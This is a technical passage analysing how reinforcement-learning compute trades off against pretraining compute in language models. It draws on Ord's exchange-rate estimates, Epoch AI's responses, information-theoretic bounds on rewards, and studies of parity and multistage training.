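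## Estimates from developers' training curves

OpenAI has disclosed little about the compute behind its reasoning models, but it has published graphs of how the scores of o1 and o3 rose during RL training. The exchange rate is a ratio of slopes, and such a graph shows a slope, while a comparison of two finished models does not. In his October 2025 essay *How well does RL scale?*, Ord used these graphs to derive his exchange rate of about 3.

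### From OpenAI's graphs to an exchange rate

When OpenAI announced o1, it showed two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against the compute of the RL run, the other against the inference compute per answer. Both have a logarithmic compute axis, and in both the points lie close to a straight line. Ord argues in four steps:

1. On the inference graph, 100 times more compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.
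2. On the RL graph, 100 times more compute raises accuracy from about 33% to about 66%. The line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.
3. Jones (2021), who studied board games, and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of Epoch AI both estimated that 100 times more training compute achieves about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute.
4. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases in inference compute. RL needs twice as many, which makes six, or a factor of 1,000,000.

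OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining compute for each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. On Ord's estimate, matching the gain from one such increase through RL alone would therefore take a million times more RL compute.

The inference slope in step 1 is fairly common. Ord finds almost the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME test, and roughly the same one for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. He adds that for some other models and benchmarks, scores level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

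He checks the RL slope in step 2 against a second graph, from the launch video for o3. The graph covers four tenfold increases in compute, three for o1 and one for o3, and accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 points on the o1 graph. OpenAI's presenters didn't explain which compute the axis measures, but Epoch AI thinks it is almost certainly RL compute. If it were total training compute, the earliest version of o1 on the graph would have had a ten-thousandth of o3's and would probably have failed at AIME, yet it scores about 25%.

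The second graph is only partly independent of the first, because three of its four tenfold increases in compute are from o1's training. The last increase compares o1 with o3, a different model. If o3 started from a better base model, or if OpenAI had improved its RL methods in the meantime, those changes caused some of the rise, and the slope for compute alone is lower than the graph shows.

Ord also compares how many tokens the models need. If RL takes twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, ten times more RL compute should have the same effect as using about √10, or roughly three, times more tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reaches the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. But OpenAI has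 not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used. Ord infers another tenfold increase from the token savings, so comparing GPT-5 with o3 cannot also test the two-to-one ratio.

An exchange rate of 3 is compatible with the CEGs from released models. The o1 part of the curve covers a thousandfold increase in RL compute, which at this rate is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's CEG for o1 over GPT-4o was about 9. The match may be a coincidence, because the curve is for AIME and the CEG is for science questions, and outsiders don't know how much RL had already improved performance before the first point on the curve.

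### Changing one link at a time

Let *a* be the number of tenfold increases in inference compute that match one tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and *b* the number of tenfold increases in RL compute that match one tenfold increase in inference compute. The exchange rate between pretraining and RL compute is then *a* × *b*, and matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute takes 10^(2ab) times as much RL compute. Ord's values are *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2. Because both are in the exponent, modest changes to either have large effects on the RL compute required.

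| Assumption | *a* | *b* | Exchange rate | RL increase that matches 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| RL slope from the o1 graph, without rounding | 1.5 | 1.82 | 2.7 | 280,000 |
| RL slope from the o3 graph, without rounding | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.9 | 640,000 |
| RL slope twice as steep | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 times more pretraining worth only 100 times more inference | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10,000 |
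| Going from 20% to 80% takes 1,000 times more inference | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 10,000 |
| RL slope twice as steep and *a* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Rounding matters least. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a rise of 60 points takes 3.6 tenfold increases, which Ord rounds to 4. Replacing the straight lines with S-shaped ones hardly changes the result either, giving about 1.2 million from the o1 graph and 300,000 from the o3 graph. Errors in reading the graphs matter more. If Ord misjudged both ends of the RL line on the o1 graph by three points, the true rise could be 27 or 39 points instead of 33, and the result could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 4.6 million.

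Doubling the RL slope reduces the millionfold figure to a thousandfold one. Ord and his critics disagree mainly about whether a change of this size is realistic.

In the row with weaker inference scaling, extra inference helps less on AIME. This makes RL look better relative to pretraining, although nothing about either has changed, because Ord takes the value of *a* from elsewhere and holds it fixed. The two studies behind that value predate reasoning models, so neither measured how longer reasoning affects a model that RL has trained to reason, which is what OpenAI's inference graph shows. A researcher with access to a family of base models could compare pretraining and RL directly on the same test, without using inference to link them. AIME would be a poor choice, since even the best models struggled with it until late 2024 and most base models would be on the flat bottom of the curve.

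As of April 2026, nobody had independently audited Ord's chain of estimates, according to *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a planning page from The Unjournal, which organises evaluations of research.

### Thin data and better recipes

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that RL gains come largely through longer outputs, and that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it had difficulty drawing strong conclusions from Ord's slopes, which came from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the compute axis.

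The November 2025 version of the essay addresses the complaint about missing numbers by reproducing a copy of the o1 graphs with relative compute figures, which confirm that each graph covers about a factor of 100. There are still few points, and the RL curves come from one developer and one kind of mathematics test. Ord argues that other companies can't be scaling RL much better than OpenAI, because their base models and reasoning models are roughly as good. That is weak evidence about slopes, since two companies could reach similar scores with very different amounts of RL compute.

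Epoch AI also expects that RL has become more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks. Epoch points to experiments in which a recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, though at far lower compute than OpenAI used. A gain of that size would cut Ord's figure from a million to a thousand or less.

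An improvement in efficiency raises the exchange rate only if it makes the curve steeper, so that each further tenfold increase in RL compute is worth more. If a new recipe reaches every score with half the compute, the curve moves to the left but keeps its slope. The developer gets a one-off saving, and the exchange rate stays the same.

An earlier article, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), gives RL a much better rate. It claims that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. That implies an exchange rate of 1 or lower, compared with Ord's 3. Epoch doesn't show how it arrived at this, and the claim concerns a period when post-training started at about 1% of pretraining compute. The rate might have been that good at the start and worse later, but OpenAI's graphs show a straight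 line, with no sign of such a change.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows accuracy on the training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, and smooth improvement on problems outside the training set. However, Meta measures compute in training steps, and a step uses more compute when the model writes longer answers. If answers lengthened during the run, compute grew faster than the number of steps, and the slope per unit of compute is lower than the plotted slope. Microsoft AI (2026) also reports long, log-linear improvement from RL for MAI-Thinking-1, which scores 97.0% on AIME 2025. Microsoft trained it without distilling other companies' models, so its gains do not come from imitating someone else's RL-trained system. These newer results make it more likely that log-linear improvement is common, but they don't provide an exchange rate between RL and pretraining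 compute, which would require the pretraining curve on the same test.

### Tasks that extra inference cannot reach

Commenters on Ord's essay objected that comparing slopes leaves out the main purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping a model. Epoch AI makes the same point with METR's software tasks. Earlier models could not do many of these tasks at any inference budget, but later models can do them after more RL.

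For such tasks, a developer can't replace 10,000 times more RL with 100 times more inference. OpenAI's inference graph doesn't contradict this, because it shows a model that had already been through RL. It doesn't show how GPT-4o, or o1 early in training, would have performed with 100 times more tokens.

Ord accepts that RL makes longer reasoning productive. He argues that customers must then pay for that reasoning in every answer, so RL does not spare developers the rising cost of inference. This rebuts the expectation that RL would improve models at a fixed cost per answer, but it is a weaker reply to the commenters' objection. If a task was impossible before RL, the value of the RL run includes making it possible, whatever each attempt costs.

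Epoch AI doubts that the cost per answer will stay high, because it estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over the eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models do better on them than on other work. Part of the fall comes from training small models on the reasoning of larger RL-trained ones.

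### Better reasoning and longer reasoning

An RL-trained model can outscore its base model because it reasons better with the same number of tokens, or because it makes good use of more tokens. Ord and Epoch AI both tried to separate these effects by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same benchmark data, but they got different answers.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord plots the scores of 3.7 Sonnet at several reasoning lengths against the logarithm of the number of output tokens and draws a line through them. The vertical gap between 3.5 Sonnet and that line is what RL added at an equal number of tokens, and he attributes the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

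| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* instead uses 3.7 Sonnet's mode without extended thinking to separate the two contributions. It calculates the CEG of that mode over 3.5 Sonnet and credits it to training. It then divides the CEG with extended thinking by this figure and credits the quotient to inference. The two factors are roughly equal, so a total CEG of 10 would split into about 3.2 × 3.2.

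Epoch and Ord differ mainly in how they treat 3.7 Sonnet's ordinary answers. Even without extended thinking, the model writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch mentions this as a source of uncertainty but still attributes the whole gain in that mode to training. Ord attributes the part that comes from the extra tokens to inference.

On MATH, gaining 28 points from 30 times more tokens works out to roughly 19 points per tenfold increase, so doubling the tokens adds about 6 points and tripling them adds about 9. If Ord counted those points under training rather than inference, as Epoch's method does, the share from training would rise from 18% to between 35% and 44%. Most of the disagreement on this benchmark therefore seems to come from how the two methods divide gains between training and inference.

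The split also depends on the unit. Ord splits the gain measured in percentage points, while Epoch AI splits it measured in the logarithm of pretraining compute, using an S-shaped curve to convert between them. Near the bottom of the scale, where 3.5 Sonnet was on Mock AIME, a few points can represent a lot of compute, so Ord's 4 points would count for more in Epoch's unit. Ord considers this and finds that the gain at equal tokens is still substantially smaller whichever S-shaped curve he fits.

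Ord's treatment of the extra tokens is the more useful one for comparing RL with more pretraining, because a CEG for RL at equal inference should exclude every gain that requires longer answers. The result is much smaller than the usual figure. If the total CEG is 10 and each benchmark point requires multiplying compute by the same factor, Ord's shares give a CEG at equal tokens of about 1.5 on MATH, 2.4 on GPQA Diamond and 1.2 on Mock AIME. Even these may be too high because, as Ord notes, the gap he attributes to RL would include any improvement in 3.7 Sonnet's base model.

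RL still deserves some credit for the longer reasoning, since allowing a base model 30 times as many tokens doesn't by itself make it reason productively for that long. How much of the gain belongs in the alignment tax depends on whether a predictor can learn to reason that long productively without RL.

Both splits describe the first round of reasoning models. Ord considers the change from one reasoning model to the next more important, but says that public data can't isolate it because newer models also contain other improvements. More RL can apparently shorten reasoning as well as lengthen it. Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking time during RL. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as it lengthened its solutions again. RL with such a penalty lowers inference costs as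 well as raising scores, but a curve of accuracy against RL compute doesn't show the savings.

### What ten times more RL costs

How much scaling RL increases total training compute depends on how large the RL stage already is. If RL uses a fraction *r* of the pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*). At Ord's exchange rate of 3, the same gain would take about 2.15 (10^(1/3)) times as much pretraining compute. If the RL slope were twice as steep, it would take about 4.6 times as much. The table gives the factor by which total training compute grows in each case.

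| RL compute as a share of pretraining | 10 times more RL | Equivalent pretraining, exchange rate 3 | Equivalent pretraining, exchange rate 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds little to the total. Ord illustrates this with the step from o1 to o3. If total training compute rose from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%, OpenAI got a gain that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

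Pretraining becomes the choice that needs less compute at about 13% with an exchange rate of 3, and at about 40% with a rate of 1.5. So Ord's claim that RL can't keep scaling on little compute holds even if Epoch AI is right about the slope. The table is somewhat biased against RL, because a larger pretraining run usually produces a larger model, which needs more compute both for RL and in use.

The gap between the two exchange rates is much larger for a step the size of a GPT generation. With the shallower slope, the step takes a millionfold increase in RL, which raises total training compute about 500,000 times if RL and pretraining start out equal. At the overall growth rate of about four times per year that Epoch AI gives, that would take between nine and ten years. With the steeper slope, the total grows about 500 times, which would take four and a half years. A hundredfold increase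 in pretraining would raise the total about 50 times and take less than three years, if there were enough text.

Ord does not expect developers to stop scaling RL. In an online discussion of his essays, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he suggests that they should divide compute in proportion to how much a doubling of each kind improves the model, perhaps 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference. This ratio follows from his exchange rates, in which a doubling of RL compute is worth one third as much as a doubling of pretraining compute, and a doubling of inference compute two thirds as much. If the RL slope were twice as steep, the ratio would be 3:2:2. Ord expects the share of pretraining to decline as high-quality text runs out.

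The low initial cost of RL also helps explain why OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, after using more for each previous numbered GPT model than for the one before. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new reasoning techniques to reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, a little over a tenth of the total cost. Epoch cautions that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. The figures also exclude experiments, which grew more expensive as developers worked out how to do RL well. Epoch estimates OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final training runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

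### How large the RL stage has become

Estimates of RL compute for individual models range from almost nothing to several times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI calculated the first three figures in the table from what Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepSeek published about their models. The fourth comes from a chart in xAI's launch video, and the last two come from Cursor, a company that makes programming software.

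| Model | RL compute as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | below 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | below 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | above 100%, counting all post-training |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | at most about 570%, counting all additional training |

The two lowest figures understate how much RL went into the results. Before the RL stage, Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from o3-mini. Both models benefited from other companies' RL, so a CEG based only on their own RL compute would make RL appear to need far less compute than it did.

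Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports scaling RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL and it only just exceeded pretraining, Composer 1's RL had used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and the 20-fold increase slightly less than doubled total training compute. Cursor reports that the model kept improving on its internal benchmark of real coding problems, most of all on the hard ones. Nobody can convert that improvement into pretraining compute without scores on the same benchmark for base models of different sizes.

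Cursor states that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the other 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, the additional training and RL together used 5.7 times as much compute as pretraining. RL alone used less than that, but Cursor does not say how much.

These shares are well above the one third or two thirds that follow from Ord's reasoning, but Cursor's situation is unusual. It builds a specialist model for programming, where RL with verifiable rewards works well, and it didn't have to pay for the pretraining. Its alternative to more RL was to pretrain its own model from scratch, which would have cost far more than the small increase in pretraining assumed in the exchange rate.

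Outsiders have had to guess how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic divide compute between pretraining and RL. In November 2025, Ord thought none of the three quite used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In a February 2026 discussion with Tremlett, he estimated that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford a training run of that size. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

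## Theory of how much RL can teach per unit of compute

Ord read his exchange rate of 3 off graphs, which don't show why RL should scale so much worse than pretraining. A possible reason from information theory is that pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while RL with verifiable rewards gives it one reward after it has generated thousands of tokens.

### Bits per episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first token to the reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits of information and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p), so a surprising result is worth more than an expected one. Weighting each result by how often it occurs gives the average information in a pass-or-fail reward:

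H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

On average, no algorithm can extract more than this from the reward. The attempt contains little that is new and useful, even if it is thousands of tokens long, because the model wrote it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that across k attempts at the same prompt, nearly all the new text is noise and the relevant information is at most k × H(p) bits.

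The table gives the bound for episodes of 10,000 tokens. The last column compares it with next-token prediction at 3 bits per token, Ord's estimate for most of pretraining.

| Success rate p | Bits per episode | Bits per token | Next-token prediction gives more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 2,600,000 |

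When one episode in a thousand succeeds, a success carries about 10 bits, but each failure carries only 0.0014 bits. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. With sixteen attempts per problem at this success rate, all sixteen fail 98% of the time.

The difference is greatest for an untrained model. Suppose the correct answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Next-token prediction shows the model that token, which provides about 17 bits of information. With RL, a model guessing at random would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of guessing it even once. This is why nobody trains a language model from scratch with RL alone.

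### Ord's version of the argument

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord starts from the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a typical vocabulary. This falls to about 11 bits once a model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can also use its knowledge of language and the preceding text. As a check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, which he takes to be about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by roughly 10¹³ tokens of training text, and again gets 3 bits per token. This is weak support, because the weights may have room for more information than training put there.

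Ord estimates how much information RL provides per token from the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and the May 2025 version about 23,000, so he puts the information at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. RL provides even less per token on longer tasks. METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens, counting input and output, for each of its software tasks, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that an attempt at such a task involves a million output tokens. RL on these tasks would then provide at most one bit per million tokens, or roughly a millionth as much as pretraining provides for the same compute.

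Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little.

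Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite providing so little information because the shortage affects breadth more than depth. RL made DeepMind's game-playing systems far better than people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind. If Ord is right, a CEG measured on the tasks used in RL training will increasingly overstate how much RL improved the model at other tasks.

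### Few bits can change a lot

Experiments with small adapters support the low bit count. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that it is wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what a model learned from a megabit or gigabit of data. According to a 2025 summary of that work, an RL run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems yields only about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. In follow-up experiments with a Qwen model, training small adapters worked as well as training all the weights.

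The ratio of bits from RL to bits from pretraining does not measure how much each adds to a model's capability. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with RL on 5.3 million episodes, so the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, one per episode. A pretraining run of the size that Ord assumes for GPT-4 offers more than five million times as many, yet RL clearly contributed much more than a five-millionth of R1-Zero's ability in mathematics.

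*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, explains the discrepancy by how relevant the bits are to the task. Next-token prediction corrects the model on every token, but most tokens hardly affect whether the answer is right, so these corrections are mostly noise for solving the task. RL corrects the model far less often, but each correction is based on whether the answer is right. SFT does worse than RL when only a few parameters can change, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* proposes a similar reason. In SFT, the model has to absorb many bits, only a fraction of which help with the task.

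On this view, RL works when the base model is only a few bits away from a good solution, and fails when the model has a lot to learn. That would explain why mid-training, which is further next-token training on material that resembles the later RL tasks, has become more important. Mid-training raises the success rate enough for rewards to carry information, and it leaves less for RL to change. A developer who gave up RL could still use mid-training, so the baseline for the alignment tax should include it.

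### A shift or a change of slope

Ord used the low information efficiency of RL to explain its poor exchange rate, but a commenter on his scaling essay found a gap in the reasoning. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain. If pretraining compute C adds b · log₁₀ C points, then the same amount of RL compute adds

b · log₁₀(C / 10,000) = b · log₁₀ C − 4b

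On a logarithmic axis, the curve shifts right by four orders of magnitude, but its slope is still b, so the exchange rate is 1 however inefficient RL may be.

Assuming a constant inefficiency of this size also underestimates how much RL adds. Under that assumption, an RL stage that used 20% as much compute as pretraining would improve the model only as much as a 0.002% increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI's estimates for the first reasoning models suggest that an RL stage of about that relative size was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

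For RL to have a shallower slope, its inefficiency must grow during training, and the commenter considered several ways this could happen. Rewards become less informative as the success rate approaches 100%, and at 99% each carries only 0.08 bits. But the model also learns less from pretraining text it can already predict, and developers can replace easy problems with harder ones. Overfitting to the training problems might also flatten the curve, though more and better problems would reduce the overfitting. Longer episodes make RL less efficient because the model still gets only one reward at the end, and they are harder to avoid because difficult tasks require long reasoning.

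In his reply, Ord accepted that a constant inefficiency cannot explain the slope and worked out how much longer episodes might explain:

1. During DeepSeek's RL run, the average answer grew from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 training steps, or by about one token per step.
2. If the length of an episode is proportional to the number of steps so far, the total compute for n steps is proportional to n².
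3. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps.
4. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would with episodes of constant length.

More generally, if episode length grows as n^k, the slope is divided by k + 1.

DeepSeek's figures imply a smaller penalty, because the answers did not start at zero length. If answers grow steadily from 500 to 9,000 tokens, going from 80 to 800 steps takes about 17 times the compute, and going from 800 to 8,000 takes about 51 times. Over both increases, the slope is divided by about 1.5 rather than 2, although the divisor gets close to 2 by the end. The fourth step in Ord's argument is also an assumption. A training step with longer episodes may teach the model more, since learning to reason for longer is much of what RL achieves.

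A little evidence comes from outside language models. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that, on a task made from images of handwritten digits, performance seemed to improve more slowly with experience when rewards depended on actions further back. However, some of the models were trained too briefly, which distorted this measurement.

Longer episodes can therefore account for an exchange rate of up to about 2. The rest of Ord's exchange rate of 3 comes from his estimate that matching an increase in pretraining compute takes 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude of inference compute. The commenter guessed that the true exchange rate for RL is between 1.5 and 2, and lower for training with episodes of fixed length. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, rather than the million times more that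 Ord estimated. This is an informed guess, but a known mechanism could produce such a rate. One possible remedy is to limit the length of episodes, as Meta did when it penalised Muse Spark for thinking time.

### A task that prediction learns very slowly

Counting bits also assumes that a model can use the information it receives. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) notes that this isn't always true. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where next-token prediction provides plenty of information that a model can't use.

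In the parity task, the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Changing any one number changes the answer, so knowing only some of the numbers gives no clue. Researchers believe that neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity from answers alone. But parity is easy to learn step by step, because each running product depends only on the previous product and the next number. For the list +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the running products are +1, −1, +1, +1, −1.

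In the training text, a fraction c of the answers are long and give all the running products, while the rest are short and give only the final one. A model pretrained on this mixture learns the long method quickly and uses it with probability c. The rest of the time it writes a short answer, which is a guess that is right half the time. Its accuracy when sampled is therefore c + (1 − c)/2.

Accuracy is much worse under greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. The first input number is the most probable opening, since every long answer starts with it and so do half of the short answers. After that opening, the probability of continuing with a long answer is 2c/(1 + c) and the probability of stopping is (1 − c)/(1 + c), so stopping is more probable whenever c is below 1/3. In that case, the model outputs only the first number, which is correct half the time.

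RL corrects this by changing how often the model uses each method. In STaR, one of the three algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tested, the model writes answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token objective. The program keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones. The odds of a long answer therefore double in every round, and the share of long answers goes from c to 2c/(1 + c). Starting at 5%, the share rises to about 10%, 17%, 30% and 46%, passing the threshold of 1/3 in the fourth round. Starting at 0.1%, it takes only nine rounds to pass the threshold.

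Tsilivis and colleagues prove these results for a simplified model built from linear predictors. The pretrained model reproduces the mixture, and it fails under greedy decoding when c is below 1/3. The number of RL rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − c)/c. The total number of training steps grows as a power of d, provided that long answers are not exponentially rare. The proof uses a reward that checks every running product in a long answer, which gives more information than checking only the final answer.

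The paper's experiments with transformers show the same pattern, and GRPO needed only a check of the final answer. With lists of 50 numbers and c = 0.25, accuracy was still near 50% after almost 13 million training sequences. GRPO then raised it to 100% with a tiny fraction as many sequences, while the answers grew from one token to fifty.

### What this implies for a compute multiplier

Prediction alone eventually succeeds on short lists, so Tsilivis and colleagues could compare how many training sequences each approach needed. They tested lists of 6 to 12 numbers, and the advantage of adding RL seemed to grow exponentially with length. At 12 numbers, only one of three runs learned the task by prediction alone. They left the other two out of the comparison, which probably makes the advantage look smaller than it was.

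RL has no single CEG on such a task, because the multiplier grows without limit as the list gets longer, even if the RL algorithm stays the same. If real benchmarks contain problems like this, a very high CEG on them would be a poor guide to the CEG on other problems.

The alignment tax could still be small. The pretrained model already uses the right method in a quarter of its answers. If it wrote sixteen answers and a simple program submitted the longest, it would be right at least 99% of the time, without RL or further pretraining. A developer could also remove the short answers from the training text, since a model trained by prediction learns the task quickly when long answers make up 75% of that text. Compared with these improved predictors, RL saves only some inference compute or the work of filtering.

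STaR is a borderline case between predictors and agents. The blog post on information efficiency claims that this kind of training does worse than RL algorithms such as GRPO. On parity, the three algorithms behaved similarly, but STaR needed 3,200 samples per round instead of 64 and was unstable in some settings.

The advantage of RL also depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining. When only 5% of the answers were long, RL did not succeed reliably after 20,000 steps of pretraining but did better after 50,000. The effect was clearer in multiplication, where Tsilivis and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on products with or without the working. For five-digit numbers with working in a quarter of the examples, greedy accuracy stayed near zero in pretraining and rose quickly under RL. For seven-digit numbers with working in only 10% of the examples, the models never learned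 the long method during pretraining, so RL could not build on it.

A pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on GSM8K. SFT on data where only 5% of the solutions included reasoning left the model less accurate than SFT on complete solutions. RL closed this gap with few training problems and then surpassed the accuracy of SFT on complete solutions, probably by drawing on what the model had learned in its original pretraining.

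However, a method that needs few samples can still use a lot of compute. In the multiplication experiments, pretraining on five-digit numbers took 21 to 38 hours on one GPU, and RL took about 3.5 hours. On GSM8K, with eight GPUs, SFT took 1.5 hours and most of the RL runs took 31 to 35 hours. The RL runs continued after matching the baseline, so their times overstate how long RL took to catch up, but comparing only samples would miss a roughly twentyfold difference in GPU time.

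### Rare rewards and warm starts

Parity shows how RL can amplify a method that the model already uses. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly RL can start when success is rare. It models pretraining as a simple network that learns which features of its input matter. A second network then uses these features to make T yes-or-no decisions per episode. SFT gives the second network a label for every decision, and some labels are wrong. RL gives it a reward only if all T decisions are correct.

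If each decision is correct with probability P, the chance of a reward in an episode of T decisions is P^T. A network that guesses at random on episodes of twelve decisions gets a reward once in 4,096 attempts, so RL begins with a long plateau. If SFT first raises P from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of a reward rises 57-fold, to 1.4%. By the formula for H(p), the information per episode rises about 32-fold, from 0.0033 to 0.11 bits. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in a real language model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, on GSM8K. Without SFT, its reward stayed near zero early in RL, while versions that started with some SFT improved sooner. In the analytical model, longer SFT before RL also improved final accuracy after RL.

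Partial credit also shortens the plateau. If eight correct decisions out of ten are enough for a reward, initial learning is 36 times as fast as when all ten must be correct. Near the end of training, however, the network often gets rewards for episodes that contain mistakes, and its accuracy improves much more slowly.

In this model, the pretrained features set a lower limit on the error that RL cannot reduce, and halving that limit takes about four times as much pretraining data. Once RL is close to the limit, no amount of further RL compute can match an increase in pretraining, so the exchange rate has no finite value. This result depends on the pretrained features staying fixed, whereas real RL can change all of a model's weights.

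The value of RL depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. With perfect labels, Patel and colleagues find that SFT is the best use of compute after pretraining, so leaving out RL does not hurt performance. When 30% of the labels are wrong, SFT still beats RL at small budgets because it avoids the plateau, but RL overtakes it at larger ones. Using both works best. The best share of compute for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls.

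The tax also depends on tuning. In the version of the model with no limit on the size of the weights, SFT with 20% wrong labels ends with an error of at least 30%, however good the pretraining. A predictor could then never match RL, and the tax would be infinite. When Patel and colleagues fixed the size of the weights and chose the best learning rate at each moment, the final error of SFT kept falling as pretraining improved.

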